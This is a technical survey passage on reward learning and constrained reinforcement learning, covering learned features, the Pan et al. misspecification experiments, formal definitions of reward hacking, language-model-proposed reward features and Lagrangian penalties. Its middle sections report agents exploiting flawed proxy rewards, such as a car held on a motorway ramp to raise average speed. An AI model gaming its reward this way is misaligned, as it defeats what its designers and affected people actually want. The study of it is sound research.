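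All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues expect difficulty with abstract features such as comfort and abrupt ones such as constraints, which is a drawback for safety. Traces also start where the feature is strongest. This is harmless for a laptop, but a trace for lava would start in the lava, so dangerous features would have to be taught in simulation or with a safe substitute.

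*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before deployment. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows how to combine them. Recent work on poorly taught features, including *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and the study by Merker and colleagues, starts with features the robot already has.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also addresses missing features, and lets people change the scene as well as move the robot's arm. In one test scene, a cup sits beside a laptop and the robot needs to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one usually moves it away from the other, so traces of the arm alone don't show which object matters. The person can show this by moving the laptop while the cup stays in place. In another scenario, the robot needs to avoid the laptop only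 while carrying an open cup. The person also gives traces with a closed cup to show that they have no preference in that case, so the learned feature has to depend on both the laptop's position and whether the cup is open.

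## Choosing the features for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic

The designer of a lockdown policy has to decide how to measure health, economic damage and public patience, each of which has several plausible measures. This is harder than giving a robot arm a missing feature for distance to a laptop, because a person can point at the laptop. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the chosen measures are slightly wrong. They defined a true reward for each task, trained agents on a deliberately flawed proxy, and scored the agents on the true reward.

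### The simulators

In the pandemic simulator, an infection spreads through a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of restrictions. There are five stages, numbered 0 to 4. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, reuse the simulator and give the true reward for one day as

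r = −10C − 10·T·L² − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|.

Here C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, s is the stage and Δs is its change since the day before. T equals 1 if the agent has just raised the stage by one level and 0 otherwise. L is 1 when nobody is infected, critically ill or dead, and falls to 0 as these groups grow to 0.5% of the population. The second term is therefore the political cost of tightening the rules for no visible reason. Tightening them when there are no infections incurs a cost of 10, the same as 100 days at the strictest stage.

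The insulin simulator models a patient with Type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a slightly inaccurate glucose sensor. Every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose based on the last four hours of readings and doses. In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving and the agent sets the acceleration of a few others. One road has a ramp where cars merge onto a motorway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration. Pan and colleagues also used a video game, Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane along a river.

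### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. Misweighting means giving the right features the wrong relative importance. An ontological error means using the wrong feature to measure the right concept, such as judging congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A scope error means measuring over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on motorways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

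They built nine proxies and trained agents of different sizes on each. Depending on the task, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell as models grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
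| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty on illness too small | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting added | Feature | No | No |
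| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Feature | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. It fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong features. Nine hand-built examples are too few to estimate how often each kind of error does harm, and the result also depends on how wrong Pan and colleagues made each weight.

In four cases the true reward fell sharply at a particular model size, and the agents' behaviour changed at that size too. In the motorway merging task, the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller models let the controlled car merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger models kept the car stopped on the ramp so that the many cars on the motorway didn't have to brake.

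Some invented figures show why this works. Suppose 20 cars travel 1,000 metres at 25 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car waits instead, the other 19 can drive at 28 metres per second, and the average speed of all 20 rises from 25 to 26.6. But each moving car saves only about four seconds, while the waiting car is stuck until the simulation ends. If that is at 300 seconds, the average commute rises from 40 to 49 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

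In the pandemic task, the larger models tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, when few people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive care use and the average stage of restrictions low, so the larger models did better on health and economic grounds. However, the omitted term penalizes tightening restrictions when so few people are visibly ill.

In the insulin task, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, the larger models' treatment cost more overall. The true reward reflected the priorities of a patient who can barely afford insulin. For a patient with good insurance, the proxy may be closer to what they want, and the larger models' treatment would be an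 improvement.

Pan and colleagues also tested measures of capability other than model size. True reward fell when traffic agents could choose acceleration more precisely, and fell slightly when the pandemic agent received more test results. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as models grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

A bad proxy can still correlate positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each agent and found it was positive in most cases, including several where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training, so a check on early behaviour makes a proxy look better than it is.

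They also tested whether a program could flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. A detector that used the average difference between the policies' actions scored 88.9% on the narrowing road but 45.2% on the pandemic task. One that used the range of the differences scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on the merging road with speeds monitored only near the merge. None of the detectors worked on every task, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

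### Why two weighted sums come apart

If the list of features is long enough, all three kinds of error are errors in the weights. When φ contains both average speed and commute time, the true reward gives speed zero weight and the proxy gives commute time zero weight. A proxy with a scope error puts weight on speed near the merge and none on speed elsewhere.

Let w be the true weights and w′ the proxy's, and let u and u′ be the vectors of length 1 in the same directions, with an angle θ between them. Suppose a change in policy moves the feature expectations μ in the direction d = u′ − u. Since u·u′ = cos θ, the two rewards change in proportion to

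u′·d = 1 − cos θ for the proxy, and u·d = cos θ − 1 for the true reward.

Unless the angle θ is zero, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so there is a direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls.

If μ moves in a random direction, the probability that one reward rises and the other falls is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. When the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, cos θ is also the correlation between the two rewards. A correlation of 0.9 then means an angle of about 26°, so the rewards move in opposite directions for roughly one in seven random moves.

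Training, though, selects changes to μ that raise the proxy, rather than random changes. At first, many of these also raise the true reward, and a well-correlated proxy gives good results. Once the policy is close to the best one for w, few or no changes can raise the true reward further, and most remaining gains in the proxy lower the true reward. This explains why the true reward can rise and then fall during training, but not why the fall is sometimes sudden.

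The same algebra limits the damage. Let μ* be the feature expectations of the best policy for w, and μ′ those of the best policy for w′. The loss in true reward from optimizing the proxy is

w·(μ* − μ′) = (w − w′)·(μ* − μ′) + w′·(μ* − μ′).

The last term is never positive, because μ′ is the best point for w′. The loss is therefore at most the length of w − w′ times the distance between μ* and μ′. A small error in the weights causes a small loss if the feature totals can't vary much. Leaving out the pandemic's political cost is a large error, because it changes that weight from −10 to 0. The agent can also repeat an unjustified tightening several times in one run.

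### When no policy can exploit a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy stays in the set after any small change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies identically.

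The proof relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure x. Small changes to the action probabilities can move x in every direction that the environment's dynamics allow. If two rewards point in different directions within that space, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, as in the calculation with u and u′. The same holds for a short feature list whenever policies can change each feature's expectation independently, so in that case the only safe weights are positive multiples of the true ones.

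The set of all random policies satisfies the open-set condition. So do two smaller sets that a designer might hope are safe: policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best possible, and policies that choose one action in each state with at least a given probability below 1.

The result changes if only finitely many policies are available, as when the agent must always act deterministically. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of these policies have different occupancy measures, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently. This second reward can rank some policies as equal when the true reward does not.

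"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can act at random, the first proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, six times out of ten, above always cleaning only the kitchen. The attic policy scores 0.6 under both rewards, while the kitchen policy scores 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

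Weights learned from data will never be exact multiples of the true ones, so by this standard nearly every learned reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the standard is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, or if the loss in true reward is tiny. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy itself before deployment.

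*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which compares the agent with a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. So an agent that improves traffic, but by less than it could have, isn't reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

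### Letting language models propose the features

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a two-stage method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), that chooses the features and learns the weights without running any policy. This is useful where trial runs are slow or dangerous.

1. A language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list what people might care about, keep the objectives that the available observations can measure, and write each one as a short Python function. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a run.
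2. The program invents pairs of feature totals within those ranges, where the two members of a pair differ in at most two features. It repeatedly picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict from the answers so far, asks which is better and fits the weights to the answers.

For example, one question about the pandemic simulator, which runs for 192 days, might compare 1% of the population critically ill throughout, under the strictest restrictions, with 1.5% critically ill throughout and no restrictions. Without the political cost, and ignoring changes of stage, the first outcome scores −19.2 − 19.2 = −38.4 and the second scores −28.8. Answering the question makes explicit a trade-off that is hard to see in the formula. Possibly no policy can produce either outcome, a weakness shared with Shi and Knox's invented comparisons, but EARS comes with experiments.

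The experiments used two target rewards for each simulator, all taken from Pan and colleagues. Only one of the pandemic targets includes political cost. One insulin target is mainly about health risk and the other about money. One traffic target combines speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, and the other is average speed alone.

To measure success, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 simulated trajectories by the learned reward and by the target, and compared the two rankings with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

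TAC = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) runs from −1 to 1. A set of 500 trajectories has 124,750 pairs, and a TAC of 0.8 means the rewards agree on 90% of them. A TAC of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) also tested whether TAC helps people choose reward weights.

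The main baseline asks a language model to write the whole reward function, in three versions. The first gives the model only the task and the observations. The second adds a realistic description of the goals, like one a careful official or doctor might write. The third adds a very detailed description, which a language model wrote after seeing the target's code, including its exact trade-offs.

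### How well the learned rewards rank trajectories

One set of tests used the target reward to label the preferences, and another used a language model that had read one of the two descriptions. No human labelled any of them. The table gives the average TAC over three repetitions for four of the targets.

| Target | EARS, 2,000 noisy answers from the target | Direct prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
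|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, financial cost | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The largest gain is on health risk, where a language model that reads the detailed description and writes the reward does little better than chance. The same kind of model does much better when it only has to answer comparison questions based on that description. This suggests that the hard part is turning words into consistent weights.

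EARS does worse than direct prompting on financial cost and average speed when the target's answers are noisy. Average speed needs only one feature and no trade-offs, so a language model can write it down correctly straight away, and thousands of comparisons can only add errors.

The two remaining targets were harder. For the pandemic with its political cost, EARS reached 0.73 with 2,000 answers from the target. With the detailed description it reached 0.32, while direct prompting scored no more than 0.14. With the realistic description, neither method exceeded 0.43. For traffic with speed, gaps and smoothness, direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS about zero with the realistic description. With the detailed description, direct prompting scored 0.17 and EARS 0.20, a difference well within the margin of error.

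The scores with answers from the target reward are probably too favourable. The target can be computed only for real steps in the simulator, not for invented feature totals, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a substitute reward to answer the questions. They fitted it on the feature totals, using the target's ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used for evaluation. These scores therefore mostly measure how well the proposed features can express the target. The tests with a language model's answers don't have this problem.

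The choice of features affected the results more than anything else in the experiments. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the simulator's raw observations as features, TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 for financial cost. For the pandemic without political cost, it fell from 0.94 to no more than 0.05. They attribute these drops to the many irrelevant observations, which lead to questions that reveal nothing useful.

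Raw observations are also unsuitable for a weighted sum when the best value lies in the middle of the range. The health-risk target puts the ideal blood glucose at about 140 milligrams per decilitre and gives a penalty of 25 at 70 and about 9 at 210, but a single weight on the glucose reading can only favour higher or lower values. The risk score converts the reading into a quantity for which smaller is always better, so one weight is enough.

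Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS with two neural networks trained on preferences between real trajectories, including good ones from agents trained on the target. One network took in the observations from every step of a run, and the other took in their totals. EARS needed substantially fewer answers than the first network to reach the same agreement, and it usually matched or beat the second.

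The networks received raw observations, while EARS used a short list of relevant features, so this comparison doesn't show that a linear reward is better than a neural one. A pandemic run has 192 steps with 312 observed numbers each, so the step-by-step network had to learn which of roughly 60,000 inputs were relevant. A fairer test of the linear form would train a network on the features EARS proposed.

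Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policies on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. All 500 evaluation trajectories came from agents trained on the target reward. An agent trained on the learned reward might find behaviour, like the car parked on the ramp, that is absent from those trajectories. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell even in cases where the proxy correlated well with it, so a TAC of 0.9 is encouraging but doesn't establish that the learned reward is safe to optimize. It is also unknown whether people can answer questions about outcomes that could never happen, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest studying this with domain experts.

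### Features that interact

Some of these targets can't be written as weighted sums of simple features because they depend on combinations of features, as with the delivery robot that mustn't go fast near a person. Suppose a robot carries coffee, and the two features are "hot" and "near a person". Hot coffee with nobody around and cold coffee near a person should both score 0, but hot coffee near a person should score −10. No weights on the two features produce all three scores.

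Two weights cannot fit these three scores exactly. The best fit by squared error gives each feature a weight of −3.3, so the robot loses 3.3 in each harmless case and only 6.7, instead of 10, in the dangerous one. Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, allows an exact fit with weights of 0, 0 and −10.

The political cost in the pandemic reward depends on rule changes and infections together. Tightening rules is acceptable in a serious outbreak, and a low infection rate is good news, but the reward heavily penalizes tightening when the rate is low, by multiplying T by L². A feature list with separate entries for rule changes and infections leaves out this product, which may be part of why this target was so hard to recover.

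The features have to be multiplied at each step, before the results are added up over the run. If the coffee is hot for ten steps and the robot is near a person for ten steps, the two conditions may overlap completely or not at all, but their separate totals are the same either way. A product feature therefore needs its own total. This is awkward for EARS, which draws each total independently and could produce a question about an impossible run, with 50 steps of hot coffee near a person but no steps of hot coffee.

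Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. With ten features, adding the product of each pair raises the number of weights from 10 to 55, and adding the products of every three features would bring another 120. By Shi and Knox's calculation, 10 weights need about 66 comparison questions and 55 need about 365. Someone checking the finished reward would also have to read all 55 weights and remember that the penalty on hot coffee near a person is spread over three of them.

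A designer who knows the field can often choose a feature that already contains an interaction, so that one weight covers what would otherwise need several. The traffic target divides the gap to the car in front by the speed, instead of using the two as separate features. This gives the time the driver has to react, and the target penalizes values below one second. A ten-metre gap gives two seconds at 5 metres per second but only 0.4 seconds at 25 metres per second.

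*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns such features from data. Each basic feature has a separate function that adjusts it to the context, so that the angle of a cup counts for more when the cup is full. The reward can remain a weighted sum with one weight per feature, and the weights still describe trade-offs between features. The extra complexity is in the adjusting functions, which also need training data and checking.

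Another way to keep the list short is to start with a few features and add more only when needed. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) alternates between looking for features missing from the current reward and refitting the reward with the longer list. For the coffee robot, a similar procedure could add just the product of "hot" and "near" and leave out the other 44 pairs, if the data include enough cases of hot coffee near a person to show that the two separate weights don't fit.

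## A two-state example in which no fixed weighting replaces a safety constraint

The designer of the delivery robot could keep it out of the lobby by limiting its steps near a person or by penalizing those steps heavily enough. If a penalty could always replace a limit, constraints would be unnecessary, because a safety cost would be one more negative weight in the reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state problem in which no penalty can replace the limit. The post examines Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward.

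### One choice and two rewards

The agent starts in the left state with probability 0.75 and in the right state otherwise. Each step gives two rewards: an objective to maximize, and a constrained reward (a cost with its sign reversed) whose expected value must be at least 0. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which gives +1 on both rewards. In the left state, staying gives 0 on both, while moving right gives +1 on the objective and −1 on the constrained reward. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

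Let p be the probability that the agent stays when it starts on the left. Then

objective = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p),
constrained reward = 0.25 − 0.75(1 − p).

The constrained reward is at least 0 when p is at least 2/3. The best policy therefore stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5.

Now add the constrained reward to the objective with a fixed weight λ. Moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0.

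| Weight λ | Best policy on the left | Objective | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move | 1 | −0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | Any policy | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent breaks the constraint when λ is below 1 and earns half of what it could when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, all policies are equally good, including the one that always moves, so no value of λ singles out the right policy.

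The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For any λ, the highest combined score is an upper bound on the objective of every policy that meets the constraint, because the constraint term is nonnegative for such a policy. The bound is 1 − 0.5λ for λ below 1 and 0.25 + 0.25λ above it. Its lowest value, at λ = 1, is 0.5, which is exactly what the best policy earns. This equality is called strong duality, and many CMDP algorithms are based on it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) extends it to a wider class of problems with long-run averages. But strong duality gives only the best achievable value. Szepesvári calls it a "scalarization fallacy" to think that maximizing the combined score with the optimal λ also gives the best policy.

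The right policy also depends on where the agent starts. If the chance of starting on the left is β, with β above 0.5, the best probability of staying is (2β − 1)/β. For β = 0.6 this is 1/3. If β is actually 0.75, an agent with that policy has an expected constrained reward of −0.25. Even the correct policy for β = 0.75 meets the limit only on average over starts, because its expected constrained reward is −1/3 from the left and +1 from the right.

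### Corners and edges

We can plot each policy as a point, with its constrained reward on the horizontal axis and its objective on the vertical axis. Always moving is at (−0.5, 1), always staying is at (0.25, 0.25), and the random policies fill the line segment between them. The constraint cuts this segment at (0, 0.5). Maximizing a weighted sum selects the point farthest in some direction, which is one of the segment's two ends unless the direction is perpendicular to the segment, in which case all its points tie.

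In larger finite problems, the achievable points form a polygon, or a solid with flat faces if there are more rewards, and deterministic policies produce all the corners. A constraint cuts off part of this shape and can create a new corner in the middle of an old edge. The best constrained policy may be at this new corner, but any weighted sum that is maximised there is also maximised along the whole old edge.

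In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy never has to randomize. If a policy randomizes between two actions in some state, its value there is an average of the two actions' values, so always taking the better action is at least as good. In a CMDP, always taking the better action may use up too much of the cost limit, so an optimal policy may have to randomize. Szepesvári cites Altman's result that a finite CMDP with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states.

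Some designers can't accept any randomness. Szepesvári mentions websites and autonomous driving, where it is hard to justify letting chance decide what happens to a person. Without randomness, a weighted sum can miss another kind of trade-off, an intermediate route that is best under a safety limit. Suppose the delivery robot has three new routes. The lobby scores 8 with four steps near a person, the courtyard scores 4 with two such steps, and the corridor scores 2 with none. With a penalty of λ per step near a person, the penalized scores are 8 − 4λ, 4 − 2λ and 2. The courtyard beats the lobby only if λ is above 2, and it beats the corridor only if λ is below 1, so it never has the highest score. But if the limit is two steps near a person and the robot must always take the same route, the courtyard is the best choice.

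If the robot may flip a coin between the lobby and the corridor, it averages a score of 5 and two steps near a person, which is better than the courtyard. Missing the courtyard is therefore a flaw in a weighted sum only when randomness is unacceptable. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues more generally that linear weighting limits which solutions an agent can find. A more sophisticated reward wouldn't help, because *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward function can express a task with several objectives only if the task is itself a linear weighting of them.

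Finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is also computationally hard. If an agent travels a road network of N towns and earns 1 each time it leaves home, a deterministic policy earns a discounted total of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it visits every other town once before it returns. An upper and a lower bound can together require exactly that total. Checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies both then means checking whether such a round trip exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a fast approximation exists for a fixed number of constraints if the policy may slightly exceed its cost limits.

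### Why a learned reward can lose the constraint

The same geometry affects inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could infer from an optimal demonstrator has unsafe optimal policies. Their proof uses a single state with two actions and γ = 0. One cost is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the other cost is the reverse, and each has a limit of 1/2. Only a policy that takes each action half the time satisfies both limits.

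This policy is optimal without constraints only if the inferred reward gives both actions the same value. But then always taking the first action is also optimal, and that violates the first limit. Szepesvári's example works the same way, where an expert who stays two times in three looks indifferent between staying and moving.

Despite this result (their Proposition 1), a learner can still be safe if it matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's mix of policies does this, so it would also take each action half the time. The danger arises when someone uses a standard algorithm to train a new agent on the learned reward. The result matters in practice because such reuse is a main reason for learning a reward.

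Proposition 2 shows that there may be no single penalty that represents the safety rules when added to the reward of each new task, even if all the task rewards are known. Lindner and colleagues keep the same two actions and limits and consider two tasks. The first task gives a reward of 1 for either action, and the second gives 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. The half-and-half policy is the only safe one in both tasks, so a shared penalty would have to make the two actions equally good in both. No penalty can do this, because the first task requires equal penalties on the two actions, while the second requires a penalty on the second action that is larger by 1.

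In Szepesvári's example, suppose the objective reward for moving rises from 1 to 2. The agent should still stay with probability 2/3, because the constraint hasn't changed. But the multiplier at which it is indifferent between staying and moving is now 2. With the old multiplier of 1 it always moves, so the multiplier has to be changed for the new task even though the constraint stays the same.

### Keeping the two sums apart

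One solution is never to merge the two rewards. The CMDP is then a linear program in the occupancy measure x, with x(left, stay) + x(left, move) = 0.75 and x(right, stay) = 0.25. The program maximizes

x(left, move) + x(right, stay), subject to x(right, stay) − x(left, move) ≥ 0.

The answer is x(left, move) = 0.25, which is one third of the visits to the left state, so the agent moves with probability 1/3 in that state. The objective and the constraint are each still weighted sums of features, and the problem comes only from combining them into one reward.

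A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, which is impractical for most learning problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* proposes a sampling-based algorithm for the program and reports near-optimal returns within the safety limits, with less sensitivity to the algorithm's settings than standard baselines show. The equivalence can also fail when the objective is a long-run average. Yu and colleagues explain that the occupancy measures of memoryless policies may then form a set that is missing some of its boundary points. In the class of problems they study, the program still gives the right value, but a memoryless policy can't always achieve it.

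### Letting the multiplier move

Many algorithms instead adjust λ during training. They raise it when the agent breaks the constraint and lower it when the agent has room to spare:

λ ← max(0, λ − η × constrained reward),

where η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0.95, η is 0.4 and the agent finds the best policy for each new λ.

| Round | λ | Policy on the left | Objective | Constrained reward |
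|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Always move | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.05 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Always move | 1 | −0.5 |

The cycle then repeats. Over each set of three rounds, the objective averages 0.5 and the constrained reward averages 0, the same as under the best policy, but no single round produces that policy. Training that stops after round 4 leaves an agent that breaks the constraint, and stopping after round 3 leaves one that is too cautious.

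Szepesvári argues that the policy itself can converge if it changes in small steps while the multiplier changes much faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, it did converge, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy changed faster than the multiplier, as in nearly all the published algorithms of this type that he knew, it kept swinging between its extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that his version converges.

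Another remedy is to keep all the policies from training and draw one at random for each run. In the table, this means moving in one run out of three. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the average has to be over policies, and averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour. Every network therefore has to be stored, which is rarely feasible for a long training run.

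One proposal, illustrated with a monitoring task, is to add the multipliers to the state. The task has a central area and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible in the centre. From the centre it has to enter one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. The agent meets all the requirements if it always chooses between its two available actions with equal probability. If it instead receives fixed bonuses for being in the regions, then depending on their values it spends half its time in the centre, stays in one region forever, or is indifferent between all policies.

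An agent with memory can solve this task without randomness, by repeating the sequence centre, first region, first region, centre, second region, second region. The multipliers supply this kind of memory, because each one grows while the agent neglects its region. The method has two phases:

1. During training, the agent learns one policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as input. For each setting of the multipliers, it maximizes the corresponding weighted sum.
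2. During use, the multipliers keep changing according to the rewards the agent collects, and the policy responds to them.

The reward is still a weighted sum, but its weights are now part of the state. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, provided some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin and the rewards are bounded and properly sampled. The objective is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between a one-step reward and its requirement. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.005.

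In a larger monitoring task, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. The method met these requirements in all 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps. By comparison, a standard method that updates the policy and multipliers together took about 8,000 rounds in the three-state task to switch policy after a multiplier crossed its threshold, because it had to relearn the right behaviour each time. The shortfall on the neglected region therefore grew larger before the agent corrected it.

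The guarantee still concerns long-run averages, so an agent that spends too little time in a region can compensate later. That is fine for monitoring, but if a robot has driven too close to people all morning, driving unusually carefully in the afternoon does little to make up for the danger it put them in.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty works when the best policy for the optimal multiplier is unique because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, that policy must then also be the best one under the constraint. In Szepesvári's example, if the constrained reward had to be at least 0.25, the agent could never leave the left state, and any λ above 1 would produce that behaviour.

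A designer may also accept a lower reward if the task allows it. With λ = 1.1, the agent in the original example always stays, which is safe but earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. The designer should still check the cost of the resulting policy, because a slightly smaller weight, λ = 0.9, breaks the constraint.

The most useful case for safety is a limit of zero, where the agent must never enter certain states and always has a way to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step forever, and asks how large C must be. Suppose transitions are deterministic, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to the trap within H steps. After that action, the discounted return is at most

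[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − γᴴC] / (1 − γ),

while an agent that stays safe earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe choice is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The penalty C has to be larger when harm takes longer to follow a mistake. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 151 within 500 steps.

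*Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies the same question for a constant penalty on failure. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large enough penalty gives the same solutions as the constraint in this setting. Many algorithms also give the agent a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. With this bonus, a large penalty can make dangerous actions as unlikely as the designer wishes, but not impossible.

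If no policy can avoid failure completely, a sufficiently large penalty makes the agent fail as rarely as possible. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that achieves this, since a smaller one leads to unsafe behaviour and a much larger one can slow down learning. This approach suits a designer who wants the lowest possible risk, but it can't express a tolerance of, say, 5%.

A penalty can also be nonlinear. In Szepesvári's example, let v be the amount by which a policy's expected constrained reward falls below 0. When a policy breaks the constraint, the objective is 0.5 + v. If we subtract ρv, any ρ above 1 makes v = 0 the best choice and singles out the right policy. If we subtract ρv² instead, the best shortfall is 1/(2ρ), which is 0.05 for ρ = 10 and never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026) describes a general pattern in which smooth penalties typically have to grow without limit to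 match a constraint, while some penalties with a kink match it at a finite size. But both kinds depend on the average over all runs, so we can't turn either into a reward for each step.

### Limits on the chance of ever failing

So far, the constraints have limited an expected total. Many safety rules, like those in Zhou and Li's tests, limit a probability instead, and two policies with the same expected total can have different probabilities of breaking a rule. Passing three people on every run gives the same average as passing thirty on every tenth run and none on the others. But in the second case, the chance of passing anyone on a given run is 10% rather than 100%, and the chance of passing more than ten is 10% rather than 0%.

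The average number of unsafe steps per run is only an upper bound on the chance of failure. If the robot spends ten steps in an unsafe area on 1% of its runs and none on the rest, it averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run. A limit of 0.05 on this average would reject the robot, although its chance of entering the area is only 1%.

Adding a memory flag to the state solves the problem. The flag starts at 0 and switches to 1 at the first unsafe step, and a new feature equals 1 only at the step where the flag switches. Without discounting, this feature's total is 1 on runs with a failure and 0 on all others, so its expected total is the probability of failure. The safety limit is again v·μ(π) ≤ d, but the number of states doubles.

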